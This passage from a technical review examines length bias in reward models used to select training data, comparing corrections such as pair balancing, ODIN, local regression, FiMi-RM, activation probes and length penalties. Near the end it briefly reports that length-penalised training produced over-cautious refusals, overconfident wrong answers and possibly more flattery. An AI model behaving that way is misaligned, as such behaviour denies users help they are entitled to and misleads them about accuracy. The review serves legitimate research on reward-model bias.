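Length plays some part in the effect of prompt difficulty. Simplifying the prompts lowered the raw win rate by 15.4 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 9.2, so about 40% of the raw loss disappears after the correction. This is probably because easier prompts got shorter answers, and the model trained on those answers then wrote shorter ones too.

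Two other experiments come closer to testing the reward model's contribution. Replacing Skywork with ArmoRM as the selector lowered the controlled win rate from 31.01% to 29.85%. With Skywork, three random PiKa subsets of the same size scored between 30.09% and 31.01%, so the drop is barely outside normal variation. This suggests that the choice between these two reward models matters little, but it doesn't show whether either is better than random selection.

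Yin and colleagues also used Skywork to pick the top 30,000 examples from Magpie-Pro. The resulting model had a controlled win rate of 20.86%, against 32.82% for PiKa. They used this to show that filtering an existing dataset can't reproduce PiKa's results. Testing whether the filtering helped at all would require a comparison with a random 30,000 examples from Magpie-Pro, and even that would test the choice of prompts as well as answers.

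### The missing comparison

A direct test would train separate copies of the same model on top-scored and randomly chosen answers to the same prompts, but none of these studies reports one. The raw win rate between the two trained models would measure the total effect of selection, and the length-controlled win rate would estimate how much of that effect remains without length. A third copy, trained on the longest answers, would show how much selecting for length alone could achieve.

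Such an experiment would have to be large. In PiKa, selection lengthened the answers by only about 4 to 6%, so its effect on the trained model may be small too. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a true win rate of 52% would be hard to tell from a tie. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 10,000 prompts. The random PiKa subsets differed by almost a point between training runs, so each dataset would also need several runs.

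## Correcting the reward model's scores

Developers can try to correct a reward model's length bias before using its scores to choose training data. Researchers have tried changing the model's training pairs, splitting its score into a quality part and a length part, fitting a length trend and subtracting it from the scores, and removing a length direction from the model's internal activations. All four methods can weaken the correlation between length and score, but fewer studies check which answers the corrected model then selects. Those studies show that a correction can look nearly perfect across a whole dataset and still create a new length preference among answers to the same prompt.

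### Changing the training pairs

The simplest idea is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues adjusted their three comparison datasets so that the longer answer won as often as it lost at each size of length difference, then trained new reward models on the balanced pairs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and score, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
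| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing removed nearly all of the correlation but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. The balanced WebGPT model is barely more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than always picking the longer answer, which matches 55.7% of the labels. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by seven points and left almost all of the correlation in place.

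Balancing also penalises long answers that are better. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons and wins those 60. To balance the data, a developer drops 20 of the 60, leaving 40 wins on each side. This lowers the log-odds of the longer answer winning by log(60/40), or 0.41, in every remaining comparison, whatever the answers contain. A model that fits the remaining pairs well therefore learns a 0.41-point penalty on the longer answer. This may be why two of the correlations ended up slightly negative.

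Adding pairs seems to reduce accuracy less than removing them. When Singhal and colleagues added pairs to the training data, the correlations between reward and length fell only to between 0.35 and 0.43, but accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, designed the added pairs specifically to separate length from content. Their method works as follows:

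1. Rewrite answers at other lengths with the same meaning, and write variants of the same length with different content, for instance by removing or replacing details.
2. Use a trained classifier to discard rewrites that changed the property they were supposed to keep.
3. Find the original pairs for which a change in length alone reverses a reward model's preference.
4. Train on the rewrites that caused those reversals, together with the same-length variants of the same answers.

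This produced 412,286 training comparisons. The researchers tested the retrained model on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 24.9% of these pairs, and the retrained model did so in 49.3%. Length no longer misled the model, but choosing at random would give 50%, so the test doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise better content.

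It is equally hard to judge whether the correction reduces general accuracy, because the original model did about as well as guessing on the first version of RewardBench. Accuracy was 48.6% before the correction and 50.6% after it, and guessing gives about 50%.

Training language models with these reward models gave clearer results. Kim and colleagues used PPO and compared the trained models' answers with those of a Llama 2 chat model:

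| Reward model used in training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Corrected with counterfactual pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
| ODIN, rebuilt by the researchers | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

Correcting the reward model made answers 45% shorter and raised the win rate on both measures. Brevity alone can't explain the improvement, since the model trained with ODIN wrote equally short answers and did far worse.

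### Splitting the score in two

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model a length output and a quality output. Training pushes the length output to correlate with response length and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it, while fitting the two together to the preference labels. After training, the developer uses only the quality output. The length output is meant to capture the part of the labels that length predicts, so that the quality output captures less of it.

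According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the original results, ODIN's quality output had almost no correlation with length and kept most of the accuracy, and models trained with it gave better answers at matched length. Later results vary. The version that Kim and colleagues built on a 3-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse than no reinforcement learning, whereas a comparison on two larger models, described below, found a modest benefit. Both groups testing ODIN were proposing a competing method and may have tuned their own more carefully.

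ODIN measures dependence on length with a Pearson correlation, so it can miss curved relationships. A score that rises with length up to a point and then falls can have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it.

### Fitting the length trend

Local regression, which Huang and colleagues proposed as a correction in 2025, allows the trend to bend and doesn't require retraining the reward model:

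1. Score a large set of answers and record their lengths.
2. At each length, fit a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving less weight to outliers. Together the fitted values form a curve, t(L).
3. Subtract the curve from each score.

The corrected score is

r − γ · t(L)

where γ sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 removes the whole curve. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the method assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. Huang and colleagues included γ for sets of prompts where this assumption fails.

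*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also fits a curve, but uses it to retrain the reward model. Its method, FiMi-RM, starts with ordinary training, which leaves the bias in place. A small network that receives only the length of each answer then learns to predict the reward model's scores as well as it can. Finally, the reward model trains again with the loss

Bradley-Terry loss + | ρ(r, r̂) |

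where r is the reward model's score, r̂ is the small network's prediction and ρ is the correlation between them over a batch of answers. The first term rewards agreement with the preference labels, and the second penalises scores that length alone can predict. The two networks take turns, training for eight steps each, so the small network's curve stays up to date as the bias changes.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly. A single straight line would therefore correct short answers too little and long ones too much.

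The paper reports accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The last column below weights the two groups equally.

| Base model and method | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | All test pairs | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
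| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a preference for length can raise overall accuracy. On Qwen, FiMi-RM seems to lower accuracy by 0.4 points, but it raises accuracy by 0.9 points when pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one are weighted equally. On Gemma, equal weighting increases the gain from 0.9 points to 3.5. Some of the accuracy that Singhal and colleagues lost by balancing their data may also have come from a preference for length. That can't explain the whole loss on WebGPT, which was larger than the advantage of always picking the longest answer over guessing.

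The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-8 selection. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same language model.

| Base model and method | Length of selected answers, in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 638 | 73.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 512 | 75.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 543 | 76.4% | 72.6% |
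| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 756 | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 684 | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 534 | 67.8% | 66.7% |

Compared with the uncorrected model, FiMi-RM selected answers that were 15% shorter on Qwen and 29% shorter on Gemma, and it raised the controlled win rate by about four points on both. Each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the improvement is fairly convincing, especially since it appears on both models. FiMi-RM's 1.2-point lead over ODIN on Qwen could easily be due to chance. Without the average length of all eight candidates, we can't tell whether the corrected selection still lengthens the data, now shortens it or does neither.

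Correcting the reward model also affected models trained on its labels. The researchers used the corrected and uncorrected reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs, then trained on the new labels with DPO. On Qwen, the model trained with FiMi-RM's labels gave answers averaging 757 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2%. The model trained with the uncorrected reward model's labels averaged 1,089 characters and had a win rate of 58.6%.

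### Removing a length direction

The probe developed by Fein and colleagues acts inside the reward model. Just before the model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over long answers and over short ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that points from short answers to long ones. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

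h′ = h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the answer lies in the long direction, and α is the strength, which they set to 1 for length.

In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum, so that r = w · h for some fixed weights w. The corrected score is then

r′ = r − α (p · h)(w · p)

The factor w · p is how much the score changes per unit of movement in the long direction. It is positive if the model rewards that direction and negative if the model penalises it, so the same formula corrects both biases. This is useful because some recent reward models penalise length, as earlier sections described.

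The probe needs few examples and no retraining. Fein and colleagues built one from long and short solutions to school mathematics problems, and applying it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

How fully one direction captures length depends on the model. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long answers from short ones using h. For the Allen Institute's model, the classifier ranked a random long answer above a random short one 99.6% of the time. After they removed one direction from h, a new classifier did so 50.9% of the time, which is close to guessing. For the smallest Skywork model, the figure fell from 100% to 77%, so h still held plenty of information about length.

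The direction may also capture more than length. Long solutions usually explain more steps, so the difference between the two averages includes the extra explanation. Removing the direction can take away the reward for useful detail as well as for padding.

### Corrections in best-of-n selection

Fein and colleagues tested the probe and local regression on the same five reward models, using the sets of 64 answers per prompt described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues analysed the results further. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt with and without a correction. The researchers fitted the corrections on one set of AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 others. For this test they built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt.

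As noted earlier, local regression cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but left all four newer models favouring shorter answers within prompts. The table compares the within-prompt correlations under both corrections:

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Local regression | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
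| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

Local regression changed the smallest Skywork model most, from a slight preference for long answers to a clear preference for short ones.

In an invented example, one prompt asks for a definition and another asks for a detailed plan. Length doesn't affect the reward model's scores among answers to the same prompt, but the model scores the plans higher than the definitions.

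| Prompt | Answer length | Original score | Fitted trend | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | **0.2** |
| Definition | 200 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Plan | 300 | 3.0 | 2.4 | **0.6** |
| Plan | 400 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The best-fit straight line through all four original scores rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it reduces the pooled correlation between score and length to zero. But the shorter answer now scores higher on both prompts (in bold), and the within-prompt correlation is −1. The original scores were tied within each prompt, so breaking the ties at random would have kept answers of 250 tokens on average. Selecting by the corrected scores keeps answers that average 200 tokens.

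For a straight-line trend, the preference that remains within prompts is

s · (slope within prompts − slope between prompts)

where s is the share of the variation in length that lies between prompts, and each slope is the change in score per token. In the example this is 0.8 × (0 − 0.01), or −0.008 points per token. The correction works cleanly only if the two slopes are equal or if every prompt has the same average answer length.

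The formula may also explain why local regression had the opposite effect on GSM8K's mathematics problems. All five reward models ended up favouring longer answers to the same prompt, and the correlations for the four newer ones rose from almost zero to between 0.07 and 0.15. Harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled trend slopes downwards, and subtracting it raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones.

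A developer can avoid this error by measuring each length and score relative to the average for its prompt before fitting the trend. Lamparth and colleagues recommend centring the correction this way, but they didn't include a centred correction in their best-of-n test. The AlpacaEval probe already largely avoids the error because it compares long and short answers to the same prompts.

The researchers also used a length-controlled win rate to compare the answers picked with each correction against those picked without it. A win rate above 50% means the correction improved the choice.

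| Reward model | Local regression | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The probe improved the choices of four of the five models but worsened the Allen Institute model's, even though it brought that model's within-prompt correlation almost to zero. Local regression slightly improved the smallest Skywork model's choices despite giving it the strongest preference for short answers. So the within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict quality either. Most of these differences are only a point or two, and length-controlled win rates can still change with answer length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the requested length moved one model's controlled rate between 23% and 29%.

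On GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong, average accuracy was 62.1% without correction, 62.8% with the probe and 61.2% with local regression. The probe's gain came almost entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The Allen Institute's model had the largest loss, falling from 71.5% to 67.9% with local regression.

These results favour the probe, but its inventors ran the comparison. They also used local regression at γ = 1 without tuning γ for each reward model, although Huang and colleagues had found that a value near 1.4 worked best on RewardBench. Local regression's failure within prompts is harder to dispute, because it follows from fitting one trend to all prompts.

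### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't be used to distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another feature or been overcorrected. This applies to accuracy as well as to correlations, including pooled ones, even if the test set has perfect quality ratings.

The proof uses a simple model in which every answer has a length, a confidence of tone and a true quality. The reward model adds all three together, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three properties are unrelated in the test set, so the correction looks flawless there. But in the answers of the language model that will be trained, length may be correlated with confidence or quality. If it is, removing the reward for length also changes confidence or quality.

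The table compares training on the corrected score with training on the original one, for four different language models. The units are arbitrary.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Another feature shifts and quality falls |
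| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so every test score is the same too.

The theorem is about reinforcement learning, but best-of-n selection depends on the same correlations. For the language model in the first row, the selection formula from earlier gives a best-of-8 quality gain of 0.50 standard deviations with the original score and 1.01 with the corrected one. For the model in the last row, the correction lowers the gain from 1.07 to 1.01.

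Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator can tell the outcomes apart by examining the answers that selection or training actually produces, provided that the evaluator can measure true quality and the other features that might change. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), and testing with two or more unrelated language models. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to confirm that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

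This check takes little extra work in rejection sampling because the candidates already exist. A developer can select answers once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones, then compare the two sets. If the comparison finds no problems, that result applies only to the features the developer measured.

Lamparth and colleagues also observed a shift of this kind in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, the same training did not noticeably change trivia accuracy or confidence.

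They suggest that shorter answers leave less room for hedging and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, but they didn't test directly whether this caused the change. The experiment used one reward model and one language model, and the 95% interval for the lower accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Reinforcement learning can push a model further from its original answers than selection can, so a corrected selection step may have smaller side effects.

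### When the prompt calls for detail

If longer answers to a prompt really are better, a correction shouldn't remove all relation between score and length. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues tested this in 2025 on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. Both length balancing and a two-output reward model more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts. Bu and colleagues' own method first analyses the prompt and then adjusts the reward to suit it, so it can treat a request for a detailed plan differently from a request for a one-line definition.

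Removing all correlation can even do more harm than the bias did. Take the earlier example in which quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length and the reward model adds an unearned 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. These are the results of best-of-8 selection with different amounts of correction:

| Amount subtracted per standard deviation of length | Gain in quality | Extra length, in standard deviations |
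|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 (the bias only) | 1.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 (all correlation) | 1.36 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.3 points gives the best selection possible. Subtracting 0.6 makes the score uncorrelated with length, but the selected answers are slightly worse than with no correction. Lengths and scores alone can't identify the right amount, because they show only the total slope of 0.6 and not how much of it reflects real differences in quality. Finding the right amount requires an independent measure of quality, such as human judgments of the selected answers.

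Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several strengths between zero and full correction when full correction doesn't improve quality. If a partial correction helps, the full correction was too strong. If none helps, the correction is probably removing useful information. Both corrections made the Allen Institute model's choices worse on general instructions, where its correlation was only −0.06 before correction, so the best strength for that model may be zero.

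## Choosing training data without choosing length

Developers can also leave the reward model's scores unchanged and change the rule for selecting answers. This is easy to try, because a rejection-sampling pipeline already has the length and score of every candidate. But each rule relies on a different assumption about how long good answers are, so two reasonable rules can select different answers from the same set.

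### A penalty for each token

The most direct rule subtracts a fixed amount for every token and keeps the answer with the highest result:

r − α · L

where r is the reward score, L is the length and α is the penalty. The hard part is choosing α. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes a way to do it without human labels. Its method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt and pairs the highest-scored with the lowest-scored for DPO training. It sets α to the value that minimises

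| average of (L⁺ − L⁻) |

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A penalty of 0.023 points per character reduced the average difference from the 1,031 characters mentioned earlier to −21.

Best-of-n selection keeps one answer and discards the rest, so a developer could adapt the method like this:

1. Choose a trial value of α and subtract α · L from every score.
2. Keep the top answer to each prompt.
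3. Subtract the average length of the discarded answers from the average length of the kept ones.
4. Try other values of α until the difference is close to zero.

This rule needs no new answers or scores. If the reward model penalises length, the search ends at a negative α, which acts as a bonus for longer answers. It compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so it avoids the error from fitting one length trend to all prompts. If score rises linearly with length, the right α is the within-prompt slope, which is ρ · s(r)/σ in the earlier notation.

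A penalty that suits one reward model may be useless for another, because their scores have no common scale. With a penalty of 0.023 points per character, an answer that is 1,000 characters longer must score 23 points higher to be chosen. The ArmoRM scores quoted earlier all lay between 0.1 and 0.2, so applying the same penalty to them would select the shortest answer almost every time.

DICE tested the penalty by training Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, for one round on pairs chosen with different values of α. Before this round, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% and its raw win rate was 10.7%.

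| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| Equal-length value (0.023) | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| Twice that value | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

The equal-length penalty raised both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. Doubling it cut the answers to 876 characters and lowered the raw win rate below the starting model's. The researchers also tried putting a length penalty in the DPO loss instead of the data. The stronger of the two settings produced answers about as long as the equal-length penalty did (2,030 characters), but its length-controlled win rate was only 16.0%.

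These results come from training on pairs, so the effects in rejection-sampled fine-tuning may well be smaller. Even with the penalty, repeating the loop can hurt performance. In the full method, which mixes in older preference data, the length-controlled win rate fell from 20.7% after the second round to 14.0% after the third.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose their penalty the same way in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, with ten answers per prompt in five languages. After two rounds, the average raw win rate rose by 12.72% and the length-controlled win rate by 5.97%. Correcting for length removed more than half of the gain, so length can still affect the result even when pairs are chosen to have similar average length.

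Some scores need no length penalty. DICE found that the best value of α was zero when a language model rated answers from 0 to 5.

The equal-length target is right only if the best answer to a prompt is, on average, no longer than the others. The DICE paper supports this assumption with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. However, an AI model supplied those preferences, and the candidates in another pipeline may differ. In the earlier invented example, where half of the relation between score and length reflected real quality, this target would remove the whole relation and make selection slightly worse than it would be with no penalty.

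Human choices would give a better target. People could pick the best candidate for a few hundred prompts, and the developer could set α so that the kept answers exceed the average length by as much as the human picks do. With 300 prompts, the standard error of that target would be about 0.06σ, which is small compared with the 0.43σ shift that selecting on quality alone produced in the example.

When the penalty is applied also matters. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a length term both when training the reward models that choose its data and when scoring with them. A flexible enough network could learn to offset the subtraction during training, which would leave the labels' preference for length in the final score.

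### A penalty on short answers

One published rule has a similar name but the opposite effect. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, proposed sentence-length-regularised best-of-n, which keeps the answer with the highest value of

r − β / L

The subtracted term is largest for short answers, so the rule favours longer ones. With β = 20, a 50-token answer loses 0.4 points and a 100-token answer loses 0.2. The penalties at 400 and 450 tokens differ by less than 0.01 points, so the rule mostly affects very short answers. Some versions of best-of-n favour answers with high probability under the language model, which tend to be short, and the researchers wanted to counteract that bias.

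They sampled 128 answers per prompt, of up to 256 tokens each, and tested the rule with five reward models on three datasets. The rule won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons against plain best-of-n, and nine of the 15 model-dataset pairs were within one percentage point of 50%. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, picked the winners, so the small gains may partly reflect its own length bias.

One of the five reward models was DeBERTa, which already favours long answers. Among its five top-scored answers to each prompt, the average correlation between length and Eurus score was 0.24 to 0.28, depending on the dataset, compared with only 0.07 to 0.11 among all the answers. If Eurus scores are a fair measure of quality, keeping the shorter of DeBERTa's top answers would have made the selection worse.

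### Near-ties, length bands and correct answers

Another option is to ignore small differences in score. The developer sets a margin and keeps the shortest answer whose score falls within that margin of the best score. The Meta-Rewarding training method uses a similar rule. The Llama 2 results suggest that a slightly higher score is weak evidence that a longer answer is better.

Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, a lead of 0.2 points corresponds to only a 55% predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer. With a margin of 0.2, the rule therefore gives up very little by the model's estimate.

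This rule can only shorten the data relative to plain best-of-n. If all eight candidates score within the margin, it keeps the shortest, which is 1.42 standard deviations below the average length. The rule makes little sense with a reward model that already penalises length. Choosing at random among the near-ties would be more neutral.

Grouping candidates into length bands would control the length distribution more directly. For each prompt, the developer would pick one candidate at random and keep the highest-scored answer in its length band. Each band's share of the kept answers would then match its share of the candidates, however the reward model's scores vary with length.

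Using length bands weakens selection. Suppose eight candidates are split into a shorter half and a longer half, and the within-prompt correlation between length and score is 0.3. Choosing a half at random and keeping its best answer removes about 70% of the length shift but also loses about 30% of the gain in score. A per-token penalty with the right slope removes the whole shift and loses only about 5% of the gain. Bands are therefore worth considering mainly when the relation between length and score is too irregular for one penalty to fit.

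Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, a developer can keep the shortest correct one. Moonshot AI did this for its Kimi k1.5 model. The developer doesn't use the reward model to choose, so its length bias can't affect which answers are kept.

The shortest-correct rule also shortens answers to easy questions more than answers to hard ones. If all eight candidates are correct and their lengths are normally distributed, the kept answer is on average 1.42 standard deviations shorter than the mean. If only one is correct, that answer is kept whatever its length. Shortening easy answers more seems sensible. However, the shortest correct answer may be a lucky guess or may leave out working that a student model needs to learn from, and sampling more candidates makes both more likely. Requiring a minimum score or checking the individual steps would help exclude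 such answers.

### Five candidates for one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for the solution to a physics problem with a short explanation, and a model gives these five answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Score − 0.003 × tokens | Score − 20 / tokens | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.10 | Correct |
| B | 150 | 2.15 | **1.70** | 2.02 | Wrong |
| C | 240 | 2.35 | 1.63 | 2.27 | Correct |
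| D | 400 | **2.50** | 1.30 | 2.45 | Correct |
| E | 600 | 2.49 | 0.69 | **2.46** | Correct |

The numbers are invented to make the rules disagree:

- Plain best-of-5 keeps D, which has the highest score.
- The per-token penalty keeps B, which is wrong. Its short length outweighs its lower score.
- Sentence-length-regularised best-of-n keeps E, because D's tiny lead is smaller than its extra penalty for being shorter.
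- The near-tie rule with a margin of 0.2 keeps C, the shortest of the three answers that score at least 2.30.
- The shortest-correct rule keeps A, which gives the right number but hardly explains it.
- Length bands of under 200, 200 to 450 and over 450 tokens keep B, D or E, depending on which band the random draw picks.

Halving the per-token penalty to 0.0015 would make it choose C as well. A small change in α can therefore replace a wrong answer with a correct one, or the reverse, and developers can't detect this from the lengths and scores. Most would probably want C here, since it is correct and includes an explanation without running to 600 tokens, but they would have to read the answers to know that.

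### Comparing a revision with its draft

Self-revisions need a different comparison because they tend to be longer than their drafts. A draft-relative rule would keep a revision only if its gain in score exceeds what its extra length alone would predict:

r(revision) − r(draft) > b · (L(revision) − L(draft))

where b is the number of points that the reward model adds per token when content stays the same. The double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues is one way to estimate it. A slope fitted to ordinary answers would be too high if the longer ones are also better.

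In the earlier example, where each revision adds 80 tokens worth 0.01 points each, a revision has to gain more than 0.8 points to be kept. If its quality equals the draft's, the rule keeps it half the time instead of 79%, and the kept answers average 240 tokens instead of 263. If the revision is 0.4 points worse, the rule lowers the chance of keeping it from 66% to 34%.

The dataset is still longer than the drafts because revisions tend to add text, and the rule removes only the reward model's bonus for length. A developer who wants shorter data could raise the rule's threshold by half a point. The rule would then keep 31% of equal-quality revisions, for an average of 225 tokens, but would also reject more than half of the revisions that are 0.4 points better.

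Under the same formula, a revision that cuts 50 tokens can replace its draft even if it scores up to half a point lower.

### What a length penalty can damage

The main warning about length penalties comes from the earlier reinforcement learning experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which a penalty made a model's answers shorter but less accurate and more confident. Their full results, averaged over four runs at each penalty, include a milder penalty. MMLU is the multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA has open questions.

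| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% | 0.26 |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% | 0.41 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. None of this was visible in the MMLU scores, so a developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

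The size of the penalty probably mattered. Lamparth and colleagues set it by hand rather than fitting it to the reward model's length bias. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the middle penalty brought them back to about their original length. At that setting the losses were small and could be due to chance. The clear damage came from a penalty that made answers much shorter than before training.

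This test also used reinforcement learning, not data selection. Nobody has shown that choosing data with a length penalty makes a model overconfident. It could still happen on a smaller scale if the shorter candidates contain fewer caveats, because the penalty would then remove caveats from the training data.

Other side effects are possible. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a length penalty led to over-cautious refusals. They also analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Selecting short answers might therefore keep more flattery. But the analysis compared answers from different models, so the pattern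 may not hold among several answers from one model.

### Auditing a filtered dataset

An audit can show whether a selection rule changed response length and whether the change was worthwhile. It requires both the rejected and the kept candidates, so the pipeline has to save them all with their scores.

The first step is to compare the lengths of the kept answers with those of all candidates for the same prompts. The median and the longest 5% are worth checking as well as the average, because a few very long answers can leave the average almost unchanged. Splitting the results by type of prompt also helps, because longer advice and shorter mathematics solutions could cancel out in the total.

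The next quantity to consider is the within-prompt correlation between length and score, including its sign. The tests of local regression showed that a pooled correlation cannot replace it.

A simpler check is to count how often the longest candidate wins. If length plays no part, the longest of n candidates should win on 1/n of the prompts. With five candidates that is 20%, compared with 30.8% in PiKa. The shortest candidate's share is also worth reporting, because some reward models favour shorter answers. Small effects need a large sample to detect. With eight candidates, a correlation of 0.1 between length and reward raises the longest answer's share from 12.5% to only about 15%, and the standard error with 1,000 prompts is about one percentage point.

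A random-selection control shows what the dataset would look like without the reward model. For best-of-n, the control is one random candidate per prompt. For revisions, it is either the draft or its revision, chosen with equal probability, which separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of scoring. For a pooled cut-off, it is a random sample of answers to the surviving prompts, in the same numbers, which separates the choice of prompts from the choice of answers. The control data can also be used for the paired training runs described earlier.

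None of these numbers measures whether the extra length is useful, so people have to read some of the long winners. In one design, raters compare answers to 100 prompts on which the longest candidate won. Each winner is paired with the best-scored answer that is at least 20% shorter. Raters see the two in random order, without scores, and choose the better one. They do the same for 100 prompts on which a shorter answer won, with each winner paired with the best-scored longer answer. If the raters reject long winners much more often than short ones, the rule is probably rewarding length. With 100 pairs in each group, the difference between the two rejection rates has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so this check detects only large differences.

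The raters can also note caveats, refusals and flattery in the same answers. If a length penalty has made any of these more or less common than in the random control, the developer can try a weaker penalty before training on the data.
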